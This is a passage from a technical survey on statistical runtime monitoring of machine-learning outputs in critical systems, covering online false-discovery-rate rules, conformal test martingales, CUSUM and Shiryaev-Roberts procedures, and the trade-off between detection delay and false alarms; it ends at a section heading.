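Running BH on many small batches does not control the FDR over the whole stream, because the guarantee applies only to each batch. Suppose a stream of 10,000 outputs contains one anomaly, and the monitor applies BH with a 10% target to 100 batches of 100. In a batch without anomalies every alarm is false, and BH raises at least one in up to 10% of such batches. The 99 normal batches can produce about ten false alarms or more, and the stream has at most one real alarm, so around nine in ten alarms can be false even though every batch meets its target.

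Online rules take each p-value as it arrives and compare it with a threshold that depends on past alarms. Foster and Stine introduced the first of these, *alpha-investing*, in 2008. The monitor starts with a budget of error, spends some of it on each test, and gets some back with each alarm. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, describe a common version called LORD. For a 10% target it could run like this:

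1. The operator sets a starting budget, say 0.05, and a schedule of fractions that never increase and add up to 1.
2. The threshold for each new output is the budget times the next fraction. Testing the output spends that amount, whatever the result.
3. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the budget grows, by 0.05 for the first alarm and 0.10 for each later one.
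4. Each addition follows the schedule from its beginning, so the threshold jumps after an alarm and then declines again.

The probability that a normal output sets off an alarm is at most its threshold, so the expected number of false alarms so far is at most the sum of the thresholds so far. LORD keeps this sum at or below 10% of the number of alarms, or 0.1 if there have been none. When the p-values are independent, this keeps the FDR at or below 10% at all times.

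This scheme works poorly when anomalies are far apart. Before the first alarm, the thresholds never increase and add up to at most 0.05, so the threshold for the t-th output cannot exceed 0.05/t. With 1,000 calibration records, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. After 50 outputs without an alarm, which takes less than a minute at one output per second, the threshold falls below that value and no later output can trigger an alarm, however strange it is.

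Rebjock and colleagues call the decline of the thresholds towards zero *alpha-death*. It also affects tests whose p-values have no lower limit. In their simulations of 20,000 observations each, the power of LORD and two more elaborate rules, SAFFRON and ADDIS, fell towards zero as anomalies became rarer.

An early alarm only postpones this. Each later alarm adds 0.10 to the budget, enough for about 100 tests at a threshold of 0.001. If anomalies occur once in 10,000 outputs, the budget runs out long before the next one. Making 0.10 last for 10,000 tests requires an average threshold of 1 in 100,000, and p-values that small require 100,000 calibration records, as with BH.

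### A sliding window and its calibration size

Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, also conclude that alpha-investing has too little power with conformal p-values. Their alternative applies BH to the m most recent p-values and acts only on the newest. Since most windows contain no anomaly, they run BH at a stricter level than the target. If π is the share of anomalies, a rule of thumb for this level is

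α′ = α / (1 + (1 − α)/(mπ))

With a window of 100 and a 10% target, α′ is about 5.3% if one output in 100 is anomalous and 0.11% if one in 10,000 is.

Krönert and colleagues also show that the exact number of calibration records, n, matters. They recommend n = νm/α′ − 1, where ν is any whole number. Their p-value leaves out the "1 +" correction, so an unsuitable n can raise the FDR above its target. Suppose m = 100 and BH runs at 10%, so the strictest limit is 0.001. With 999 calibration records, a normal output meets this limit with a probability of exactly 0.001. With 1,000 records, the probability is 2/1001, almost twice as high. With the standard conformal p-value, the probability never exceeds the limit, but an unsuitable n loses some power to rounding. The recommended sizes avoid this loss.

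For one anomaly in 10,000, the formula gives a minimum of 90,999 records, close to the 100,000 above. A longer window would not reduce this minimum. The proofs assume independent observations and isolated anomalies. The rule of thumb also needs an estimate of π, and an operator who has seen few faults can hardly estimate it with confidence.

*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (Krönert, Hattab and Celisse, 2024) presents a later method that lets the monitor revise recent decisions until enough data has arrived to settle them. This is useful for diagnosing a fault, but a revision comes too late for a setpoint that the batteries have already followed.

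### Forgetting old alarms

Rebjock and colleagues prevent alpha-death by changing the error rate that the rule controls. In their *decaying-memory* FDR, each new output multiplies the weight of every past alarm by δ, a factor slightly below 1. As the weight of old tests shrinks, the budget they used becomes available again, and the threshold never falls below αη(1 − δ), where η is a small constant in the denominator of the error rate. In the simulations, the decaying-memory versions of LORD and SAFFRON controlled this error rate and still detected a substantial share of anomalies when these were very rare.

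This guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and, for simplicity, η = 1, the lowest threshold is 0.001. On a healthy stream with one output per second, that gives the same 86 false alarms a day as at the start of this section. The rule still meets its target because its memory covers only about the last 100 outputs, which contain 0.1 false alarms on average. But an operator who reviewed a month of alarms from this stream would find that all of them were false. Rebjock and colleagues also report that the ordinary share of false alarms rose as anomalies became rarer in their simulations.

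They also compared their rules with a fixed threshold and found a similar trade-off between precision (the share of alarms that are real) and power. The decaying rules let the operator state a target in advance, without labelled anomalies, which is a modest advantage for a monitor in a critical system. A longer memory would make the target more meaningful, but it would also lower the minimum threshold and so require more calibration records.

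Time series add a difficulty because neighbouring p-values are rarely independent. If each p-value depends only on the previous L, the monitor can wait L outputs before adding the credit for an alarm to its budget. The guarantee then covers the *marginal* FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, rather than the expected share of alarms that are false. In a test on server data with simple p-values that ignored dependence, neither the ordinary nor the decaying rules kept exactly to the ordinary FDR target, but the decaying rules kept much closer to the decaying-memory target.

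### Evidence that tolerates dependence

*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the p-value with an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for normal outputs, whatever decisions came before. Large e-values indicate anomalies. If the threshold for an output is 0.001, the alarm goes off when its e-value reaches 1/0.001 = 1,000. A non-negative number that averages at most 1 can reach 1,000 at most once in 1,000 times, so the false-alarm probability is at most 0.001. The e-values may depend on each other in complicated ways, because the limit on the average only has to hold given the past.

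The drawback is that the error budget never grows. With a 10% target, the monitor has a total of 0.1 to use over its whole lifetime. Alarms instead reduce how much of the budget later tests use, because each test uses its threshold divided by one plus the number of earlier alarms. After nine alarms, a test at a threshold of 0.001 uses 0.0001. On a stream with few alarms, the reduction is small and alpha-death returns. Zhang and colleagues offer decaying-memory versions to counter it.

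In simulations with correlated data and a 5% target, SAFFRON greatly exceeded the target. The two new rules, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, stayed within it and had much more power than e-LOND, an earlier e-value rule. The researchers also applied the three e-value rules to half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, with a target of 10%. The data include five known disruptions, including a marathon and a snowstorm. e-LORD flagged 47 half-hours, 8.5% of them outside the periods marked as disruptions, and e-LOND flagged 33, 6.1% of them outside those periods.

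The taxi result is weak evidence about dependent data, because the researchers removed the trend and seasonal pattern and then assumed the remainder was independent. Their e-values were also likelihood ratios, which need a statistical model of both normal and anomalous data. A monitor could compute e-values from conformal ranks instead. But such an e-value can never exceed n + 1, because a normal output takes the top rank with probability 1/(n + 1) and the average e-value for normal outputs must stay at 1 or below. With 1,000 calibration records, the monitor again cannot meet any threshold below about 0.001.

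### Learning from checked alarms

Operators often find out later whether an alarm was real. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses this feedback to restore part of the false-alarm budget. A test on a real anomaly cannot produce a false alarm, so once someone confirms the anomaly, the budget used for that test becomes available for later ones. The method also works when feedback is delayed, or when people check only the outputs that raised an alarm.

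When anomalies are rare, the refund is tiny. If the threshold was 0.001 at the time of a real alarm, confirming the alarm returns only 0.001, while LORD already adds 0.10 for the alarm itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that feedback recovers little when there are few anomalies. The lowest share of anomalies in their comparison of thresholds was 20%, far above what a power grid operator would expect.

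The paper's second use of feedback is more promising for critical systems. After each decision, the monitor receives the output's true label and, if the output was normal, adds its score to the calibration set. If the normal records are exchangeable, this makes the p-values of normal outputs independent of each other, unlike p-values that all use one fixed calibration set. The calibration set also keeps growing, and at one output per second it would pass 100,000 records in a little over a day.

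This requires a quick verdict on every output, including those that raised no alarm. A load forecast for the next few minutes nearly meets this requirement because the meter soon supplies the true value, but an engineer would have to judge each setpoint. The proof covers only the marginal FDR, and only for a cautious version of the rule in which only confirmed false alarms add the usual credit to the budget. The more powerful version, which adds credit for every alarm, stayed within its target in simulations, but Lu and colleagues have no finite-sample proof for it.

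## Accumulating evidence that outputs have changed

Alarm rules that test outputs one at a time can miss a change that makes every output slightly odd. Suppose the households with new heat pumps keep evening demand in the upper half of its old range, and the monitor uses demand itself as its score. Every p-value is then below 0.5, but hardly any are small enough to trigger an alarm. Yet if nothing had changed and the evenings were independent, the chance of 30 p-values in a row below 0.5 would be about one in a billion.

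To use this evidence, a monitor needs a running total, such as a *conformal test martingale*, that grows when p-values keep coming out low but rarely gets large on a healthy stream, however long the stream lasts.

### A bettor's wealth

In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) describes the martingale as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
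2. Before each output, the gambler chooses a betting function f, which gives a payoff of zero or more for every possible p-value. The payoffs must average 1 over uniform p-values. The choice can depend on earlier p-values but not on the next one.
3. The output arrives, and the monitor multiplies the wealth by f(p).
4. If the wealth reaches a threshold, such as 100, the monitor raises an alarm.

After n outputs, the wealth is f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × ... × fₙ(pₙ). While outputs are normal, each payoff averages 1, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next output equals the current wealth. Mathematicians call this kind of fair game a "martingale". Each payoff is also an e-value, but here the monitor multiplies the e-values instead of comparing each with its own threshold.

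One simple choice is the power bet, f(p) = 0.5/√p. It is a fair bet because the integral of 0.5/√p from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. It pays as follows:

| p-value | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 5, then 25, then 125, which exceeds a threshold of 100. A monitor that tested each output separately at a 0.001 threshold would not have raised an alarm for any of the three.

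If the heat-pump evenings are spread evenly over the upper half of the old range, the power bet typically gains about 17% an evening and reaches 100 after about 30 evenings. A bolder bet, which is also fair, doubles the wealth whenever the p-value is below 0.5. It reaches 128 after seven evenings, but a single p-value above 0.5 would reduce the wealth to zero permanently.

Since nobody knows what a fault will look like, it is sensible to spread the wealth over several bets, and an average of fair bets is still fair. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which starts with the wealth in three equal parts. One part bets on low p-values with a payoff of 1 − (p − 0.5), another bets on high ones with 1 + (p − 0.5), and the third doesn't bet. Before each output, the strategy pools 1% of the wealth and divides it equally among the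 three, so that no part runs out.

Multiplying payoffs is fair only if each p-value is uniform regardless of the earlier ones. In Vovk's construction, the monitor ensures this by ranking each new output among all outputs so far, including those that arrived during monitoring, and breaking ties at random. If the outputs are exchangeable, knowing how the first 1,000 rank among themselves gives no information about how the next one will rank, so the p-values are independent.

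### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality limits how often a fair game can make a gambler rich. If the wealth starts at 1 and never goes below zero, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose each gambler stops betting as soon as their wealth reaches 100. The game stays fair, so the average wealth at any later time is still 1. Gamblers who have stopped hold at least 100 and the others hold at least zero, so if more than 1% had stopped, the average would be above 1.

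A monitor with a threshold of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it runs for years. Vovk and colleagues also consider running three martingales on the same stream and acting when any of them reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 3%.

Engineers can choose a threshold from simulated wealth paths instead of relying on Ville's bound alone. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that p-values from normal outputs behave like independent uniform random numbers whatever the data, so engineers can simulate the wealth of a normal stream exactly.

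Unlike the earlier alarm rules, the martingale tests whether the stream has changed, so an alarm does not identify a faulty output. The martingale is also a poor guard against a single bad setpoint. With 999 calibration records, the most extreme output multiplies the power bet's wealth by only about 16, so a single unit error like the one in the grid simulation would not raise the wealth from its starting value of 1 to 100. A critical system therefore also needs a check on each output.

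Accumulating evidence also makes the monitor sensitive to small violations of exchangeability. If p-values from a healthy grid run slightly low every winter, that bias adds up and will eventually set off a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the calibration scores so that the monitor can adapt to some expected changes.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts

On a healthy stream, the average wealth across gamblers stays at 1, but only because a few get very lucky. Most lose money. With the power bet, wealth typically falls by about 18% per normal output. After 100 normal outputs, or 25 hours on the simulated feeder, a typical gambler has about 4 billionths of the initial wealth. Reaching 100 then takes 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row, compared with three when starting from the initial wealth.

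Vovk and colleagues address this with two older procedures for detecting changes. The *CUSUM* statistic is the present wealth of a gambler who started with 1 at the best possible moment in the past. The *Shiryaev-Roberts* statistic is the combined wealth of a crowd of gamblers, one of whom joins with a wealth of 1 before each output. If Sₙ is the ordinary wealth after n outputs, the two statistics are

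Cₙ = the largest value of Sₙ/Sᵢ over all i < n = max(Cₙ₋₁, 1) × fₙ(pₙ)

Rₙ = the sum of Sₙ/Sᵢ over all i < n = (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) × fₙ(pₙ)

Both start at zero, and the monitor needs to store only the latest value. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row now raise either statistic to at least 125, no matter how long the stream was healthy beforehand.

The false-alarm guarantee is weaker because the crowd brings in new money with every output. After n normal outputs, the crowd has brought in n units of money and, because the game is fair, holds n on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the crowd holds c, the crowd must on average have brought in at least c by then. The *average run length*, which is the expected number of normal outputs before the first false alarm, is therefore at least c. The CUSUM statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, so its average run length is also at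 least c. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves that both conformal procedures are valid, but finds that a version of CUSUM that uses conformal e-values can be invalid.

A threshold of 100 guarantees an average run length of only 100 outputs. An operator of the simulated feeder who wants an average of at least a year between false alarms needs a threshold of 35,040, which the power bet reaches after seven consecutive p-values of 0.01. At one output per second, an average of a month requires a threshold of about 2.6 million, which the power bet reaches after six consecutive p-values of 0.001. P-values of that size require only about 1,000 calibration records, whereas a monitor that judges each output separately needs a month of records. Accumulating evidence therefore allows a monitor to use a small calibration set, provided that the fault lasts for several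 outputs.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines from measurements, then ran the monitor on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. When the score was a neural network's signed prediction error, plain wealth took a median of 55 red wines to raise an alarm at a threshold of 100. CUSUM also took 55 at a threshold of 10,000, and Shiryaev-Roberts took 51 at a threshold of 1,000,000.

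The choice of score made more difference than the choice of procedure. When the model was instead a support vector machine, plain wealth had a median delay of 156 red wines with the signed error and 720 with the absolute error. At least a quarter of the runs with the absolute error raised no alarm during the red wines.

### An early test in simulated cars

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied these ideas to driving. Its experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The detectors checked the camera images fed to a network instead of the network's outputs, and later work on fixed calibration sets has replaced the paper's statistical argument.

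In the main test, a simulated car approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour. One neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second controlled the brakes. Cai and Koutsoukos had trained the first network on clear weather and light rain, and its average error on test images of that kind was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the cars collided.

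Their main detector obtained several p-values from each camera frame using a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution instead of a single set of numbers. The detector worked as follows:

1. Draw N random encodings of the frame and turn each into a reconstructed image.
2. Score each reconstruction by its squared difference from the frame, and compute its p-value from 2,040 calibration images.
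3. Combine the N p-values by multiplying power bets, averaged over all bets of the form εp^(ε−1) with ε between 0 and 1. (The power bet above is the case ε = 0.5.)
4. Add the logarithm of the result to a running CUSUM total, subtract a constant, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. Raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

A second detector used a network trained to map normal images close to a single point, and scored each image by its distance from that point. It computed one p-value per frame and combined the p-values from the last N frames.

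Of the 200 test drives, 92 included rain beyond the training range. Both detectors caught all 92. They raised false alarms on zero to two of the other 108 drives, depending on the settings. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames after the rain left the training range, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, and a car at 97 kilometres per hour travels about 27 metres in a second.

The computation time varied much more. The second detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame for any N. The autoencoder took 19 milliseconds with five reconstructions, 37 with ten and 75 with twenty. New frames arrived every 50 milliseconds, so twenty reconstructions were too slow for real-time use.

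In another test, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The autoencoder detector raised an alarm in all 105 drives, although the attack caused a crash in only 69 of them. Every drive contained an attack, so the test could not measure false alarms.

Ville's inequality does not cover either detector. All N reconstructions come from the same frame, so a frame that is slightly hard to reconstruct makes all N p-values small at once. Cai and Koutsoukos saw the total rise on a normal drive when a speed-limit sign came into view. In the extreme case where two p-values are always equal, two power bets multiply the wealth by 0.25/p, which has an infinite average over uniform p-values instead of 1. The p-values of successive frames are not independent either, as the paper acknowledges. The low false-alarm counts are therefore experimental results for thresholds that the researchers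 tuned to keep the average delay below 25 frames. Later robotics work, such as *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, runs several martingales at once to identify what caused a shift.

### How a lasting fault starts to look normal

Vovk's construction adds every new output to the reference set. After a shift, the set starts to include faulty outputs, so the monitor increasingly compares new faulty outputs with earlier ones. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this *test-time contamination* in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their simulation, the average p-value moved sharply away from 0.5 at the shift and then drifted back.

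In the heat-pump example, this can destroy much of the evidence. Suppose the record contains 100 evenings from before the change. The first evening afterwards has a p-value between 0 and 0.5. Once 56 new evenings have joined the record, the next p-value can be anywhere between 0 and about 0.68, because each new evening is now also compared with the other new ones. At that point the power bet typically stops adding to the monitor's wealth, which peaks at about 32 and then falls. The wealth may therefore never reach 100, even though the change is permanent. With an unlimited record of old evenings, it would typically have reached 100 after about 30 new evenings.

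Drastic faults usually set off the alarm before contamination matters, so the main danger is a moderate, lasting fault. Vovk and colleagues saw the effect of contamination in one of their wine runs, where wealth stopped growing partway through the red wines.

If a monitor has no record from before a shift, it cannot detect the shift, because the faulty outputs are exchangeable with each other and their p-values are therefore uniform. In experiments reported in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), conformal test martingales did not grow in this situation. Even when monitoring began slightly before the shift, they detected a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent in only a small fraction of runs.

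### Why a fixed calibration set needs different bets

The obvious remedy, ranking every output against the same fixed calibration set, means the p-values are no longer independent. They tend to be too low or too high together, and this bias never goes away because the set never changes.

A gambler who bets against the same calibration set thousands of times can learn which way it is biased and profit from it. With 1,000 calibration records, the average p-value of normal outputs typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.009. Against a bias of that size, the best bet of the form 1 + η(p − 0.5) increases wealth by about 0.05% per output, so wealth reaches 100 after roughly 9,200 outputs. At one output per second, this causes a false alarm in about two and a half hours. Shaer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this naive method exceeds its false-alarm limit, especially when the calibration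 set is small.

Their solution is to charge a fee on every bet:

payoff = 1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε

The number η sets the direction and size of the bet, and the monitor learns it from past p-values. The fee depends on ε, a limit on how far the calibration set is likely to misrepresent normal outputs. A standard inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n calibration records, where δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. If the limit holds, the average normal p-value is within ε of 0.5, so the fee cancels any profit the gambler could make from the calibration set's bias, and Ville's inequality applies again. Bates and colleagues' corrected p-values use the same idea, but they cover a single batch of outputs rather than an endless stream.

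With δ = 0.1, the fee is 0.039 per unit bet for 1,000 records and 0.122 for 100. A shift that moves the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.45 is therefore detectable with 1,000 records but not with 100. Shaer and colleagues prove that if the shift exceeds the fee, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm, a guarantee they say earlier conformal martingales lacked. They also tested the method on corrupted photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. It detected the change faster than the growing yardstick with 500 or more calibration images, but not with 100.

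For at least 90% of calibration sets, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but the guarantee sets no limit for the rest. With α = 0.05, the overall chance could be as high as 14.5%, according to a bound in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026). An operator who wants 5% overall could lower α to about 0.04 and δ, the maximum share of calibration sets without a limit, to 0.01. With 1,000 records, this raises the correction for sampling error from 0.039 to 0.051. Liu and colleagues also found that the median detection delay in one simulation grew from 24 outputs to 216 when 4,000 normal outputs came before the shift, a problem they address by restarting the betting.

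### The exact odds of each rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, do without the fee by calculating how the p-values depend on each other. The n calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. The first new output is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into a particular gap, that gap is probably wider than average, so the next output is more likely to fall there too. After t − 1 normal outputs, the probability that the next one falls into gap j is exactly

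(1 + number of earlier outputs in gap j) / (n + t)

The formula holds for any distribution of scores, provided the calibration records and new outputs are independent draws from it. Under that assumption, the probability that three new outputs in a row score above all of 999 calibration records is 1/1000 × 2/1001 × 3/1002, or about 1 in 167 million. If the p-values were independent, it would be one in a billion. Treating them as independent would therefore exaggerate the evidence sixfold after three such outputs, and 120-fold after five.

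The gambler now bets by assigning a probability to each gap. When the output arrives, the monitor multiplies the gambler's wealth by the probability the gambler gave to the gap where the output landed, divided by that gap's probability on a healthy stream. This payoff averages exactly 1 when the stream is healthy, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, with no δ to add. Like the guarantee for an ordinary conformal p-value, this bound holds on average over calibration sets, so an individual monitor can have a higher chance of a false alarm.

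Kuang and Xia reran nine simulations from the paper by Shaer and colleagues, with 1,000 calibration records each. Their method needed 10% to 23% fewer outputs than the fee-based method to detect 80% of the shifts. The gap was much larger with few records. On corrupted images, the three methods needed the following numbers of outputs to reach 80% detection:

| Calibration images | Exact odds | Growing yardstick | Fee on bets |
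|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These figures are for a bet that scores have moved up or down. Such a bet fails if scores spread out equally in both directions, because the high and low p-values cancel out. This can happen when a forecaster's signed errors grow but still average zero. Kuang and Xia simulated three symmetric changes, including one in which the spread grew by half. All the methods that bet on direction almost never detected these changes within 1,000 outputs, while a bet on the distance from the middle rank nearly always did. Splitting the wealth equally between the two kinds of bet worked nearly as well as the better one in each case. Scoring the absolute error would also make a wider spread show up as higher scores, but on the wine data it was slower to detect change than scoring the signed error,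 so using both kinds of bet is safer.

Even with exact odds, each new output adds less evidence as the shift continues. As outputs pile up in the same gaps, the correct probabilities of those gaps rise, so bets on further outputs there gain less. The average gain per unit bet halves after about n shifted outputs. This happens because a long run of high scores could mean either that the outputs have changed or that the calibration set contained too few high scores, and more outputs from the same stream cannot distinguish the two.

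Kuang and Xia turn this into a ceiling on power that applies to every method whose false-alarm guarantee holds for all score distributions. Suppose the shift is present from the first monitored output. An endless stream would reveal the new distribution perfectly, but only the n calibration records contain information about the old one. No monitor can therefore do better than a test that already knows the new distribution and checks whether the n records could have come from it. For normally distributed scores whose average moves by μ standard deviations, the ceiling is

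power ≤ Φ(√n × |μ| − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the ceiling is 26% with 100 records and 94% with 1,000. With only 19 records, the number of runs used to calibrate the surgical robot's monitors, even a move of half a standard deviation would escape detection at least 30% of the time, however long the monitor ran.

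## How detection delay trades against false alarms

Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. In a well-designed monitor, making false alarms ten times rarer may delay detection by only a few more outputs. In a badly designed one, the delay can grow in proportion to how long the system ran normally before the fault.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

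Ville's inequality limits the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts instead guarantee a minimum average run length.

A monitor with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm stays silent forever on at least 99% of healthy streams, so its average run length is infinite. The average would be infinite even if the monitor stayed silent forever on only 1% of healthy streams. A monitor with a finite average run length, such as one year, therefore has a 100% chance of eventually raising a false alarm on a healthy stream.

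In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) recommend the lifetime limit when false alarms have unacceptable consequences and the average run length when occasional ones are tolerable. An operator might want the lifetime limit for an alarm that shuts down a plant, and the average run length for one that prompts an engineer to check a forecaster.

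A monitor can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, if it has a 50% chance of a false alarm on its first output and otherwise runs for two years without one, its average run length is about a year. Shiryaev-Roberts limits the chance of an early false alarm. Its gamblers bring in one unit of money per output, so the chance that their total reaches c within m normal outputs is at most m/c. On the simulated feeder, a threshold of 35,040 gives an average run length of at least a year, and the chance of a false alarm in the first week (672 outputs) is at most 672/35,040, or 1.9%.

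### How old evidence slows a monitor

While outputs are normal, the logarithm of the power bet's payoff, 0.5/√p, averages ln 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.193, so after 1,000 normal outputs the log-wealth is typically about −193. A p-value of 0.01 adds only 1.61, so the gambler needs about 120 of them to recover the initial wealth and three more to reach a threshold of 100. On the feeder, ten healthy days would add more than a day to the detection delay, and a healthy year would add about 44 days, even if every later p-value were 0.01.

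Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse a case in which the gambler uses exactly the right bet for the coming shift. Even then, when the healthy period is long, the detection delay almost certainly exceeds 9% of that period.

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts avoid this loss when the gambler uses a single fixed bet. But a sensible gambler spreads money over several bets, and then past outputs can still delay detection by changing how the money is divided among them. In one of the paper's examples, a bold bet on higher scores and a milder bet on lower scores start with equal wealth. Normal outputs reduce the bold bet's log-wealth by 0.041 per output and the mild bet's by 0.010. After 1,000 normal outputs, the mild bet holds almost all the remaining money. If the scores now rise, the bold bet needs about 340 outputs to overtake the mild one. Until then the total wealth mostly keeps falling, so there is no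 growth for CUSUM to detect.

The paper states this result in terms of the average run length. The delay can be of the order of the square root of the average run length, which is 100 for a run length of 10,000 and about 1,600 for 2.6 million. The square root appears because the healthy period before the change in these examples lasts about that many outputs, and the delay is again proportional to the healthy period. In another of these examples, the gambler bets on a rise in scores, but the scores bunch around the middle, so that delay comes mainly from a wrong bet.

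### Restarting the bets

Starting a new set of bets before every output fixes this. The set started right after the last normal output has lost no money, and its money is split evenly rather than in proportions distorted by earlier normal outputs.

To guarantee an average run length, each new gambler brings in one unit of money, as in Shiryaev-Roberts. To limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm, the total has to stay at one unit, so the monitor divides that unit in advance among all the gamblers who will ever start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give gambler k the share

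w = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k)

These shares add up to 1, and they shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until their start time.

With a 1% lifetime limit on the probability of a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 100. The gambler who starts after 1,000 normal outputs has about 1/48,000 of a unit and must multiply it by 4.8 million to reach the threshold alone. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough, compared with 123 without restarting. After a year of normal operation on the feeder, 13 in a row are enough with restarting, compared with about 4,200 without it.

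Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated normally distributed scores whose mean rose from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations after 250 to 2,000 normal outputs, with a 5% lifetime limit. They followed each stream for five times as long after the change as before it. Without restarting, the monitor detected none of the shifts. With restarting and the same bet, it detected 68% of the shifts that occurred after 500 normal outputs and all of those that occurred after 2,000, with median delays of about 35 to 38 outputs.

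After only 250 normal outputs, however, the restarted monitor detected 28% of the shifts. The simulation used a growing reference set, and restarting recovers lost wealth but does not undo the contamination of that set.

### The shortest possible delay

How quickly a monitor can detect a change depends on how different the new outputs are from the old. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures this. If p₀ is the probability density of outputs before the change and p₁ the density afterwards, then

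KL = the average of ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) over outputs x from after the change

An output that is ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the old has a log-likelihood ratio of ln 10, or about 2.3. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio over outputs from the new distribution. It is also the average log-wealth per output that a gambler who knew both distributions could earn, so the gambler would need about ln(c)/KL outputs to turn one unit into c.

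This gives the delays Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove for their restarted method. To leading order, the delay is ln(ARL)/KL for a monitor with a set average run length (ARL), and ln(T)/KL for one with a lifetime limit on false alarms when the change comes after T normal outputs. They also prove that no monitor under comparable limits on false alarms can have a shorter delay to leading order, even if it is designed with knowledge of the distributions before and after the change.

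For normally distributed scores whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, KL = μ²/2. The shift of 1.2 in the simulation therefore has a KL divergence of 0.72. For an average run length of 10,000 outputs, the leading-order delay is 9.21/0.72, or about 13 outputs. For 2.6 million, it is about 21 outputs. What this means in hours or seconds depends on how often the component produces an output:

| Output rate | Average run length | Detection delay |
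|---|---|---|
| 30 per second | 10,000 outputs = 5.6 minutes | 13 outputs = 0.4 seconds |
| 30 per second | 2.6 million outputs = 1 day | 21 outputs = 0.7 seconds |
| One per 15 minutes | 10,000 outputs = 104 days | 13 outputs = 3.2 hours |
| One per 15 minutes | 2.6 million outputs = 74 years | 21 outputs = 5.1 hours |

The same run length in outputs can be far too short for a camera and needlessly long for a grid dispatcher. An operator should therefore choose the run length in days or years, then convert it to outputs.

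Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the run length, extra protection against false alarms adds little delay. For this shift, making the run length ten times as long adds about three outputs to the delay. An operator of the feeder who wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over a ten-year service life could use Shiryaev-Roberts with a threshold of 35 million, since m/c is then 1%. The leading-order delay would be about 6 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for an average run length of one year. For a system with a known service life, this protects about as well as a lifetime limit.

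A higher threshold can also help an operator work out when the fault began, and therefore which past outputs to recheck. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) computes a range of likely starting points after a conformal CUSUM alarm. In its simulations, the range widened with the length of the healthy period before the fault when thresholds were low, but stayed bounded when thresholds were higher and alarms came later.

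These delays are still best treated as a benchmark, because a leading-order formula is accurate only for extremely long runs. For a change after 1,000 normal outputs, ln(T)/KL gives a delay of about 10 outputs, whereas the simulated median was 37. The formula omits the evidence needed to meet the 5% limit. The simulated bet also suited the shift poorly, with log-wealth growing by less than 0.3 per output out of a possible 0.72.

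The proof of the optimal delay uses a more elaborate monitor, which the simulations did not test. This monitor builds a histogram of recent ranks to estimate which ranks have become more common. But the paper's bin-count formula gives the histogram only one bin until the run length exceeds e²⁵⁶, or about 10¹¹¹ outputs, and a single bin can't show which ranks have become more common. At any realistic run length, the monitor therefore depends on the score and bets that the engineers chose.

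The theory also assumes independent outputs. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 13 frames contain much less evidence than 13 independent outputs. Doubling a camera's frame rate would therefore not halve the delay in seconds.

### Restarting with a fixed calibration set

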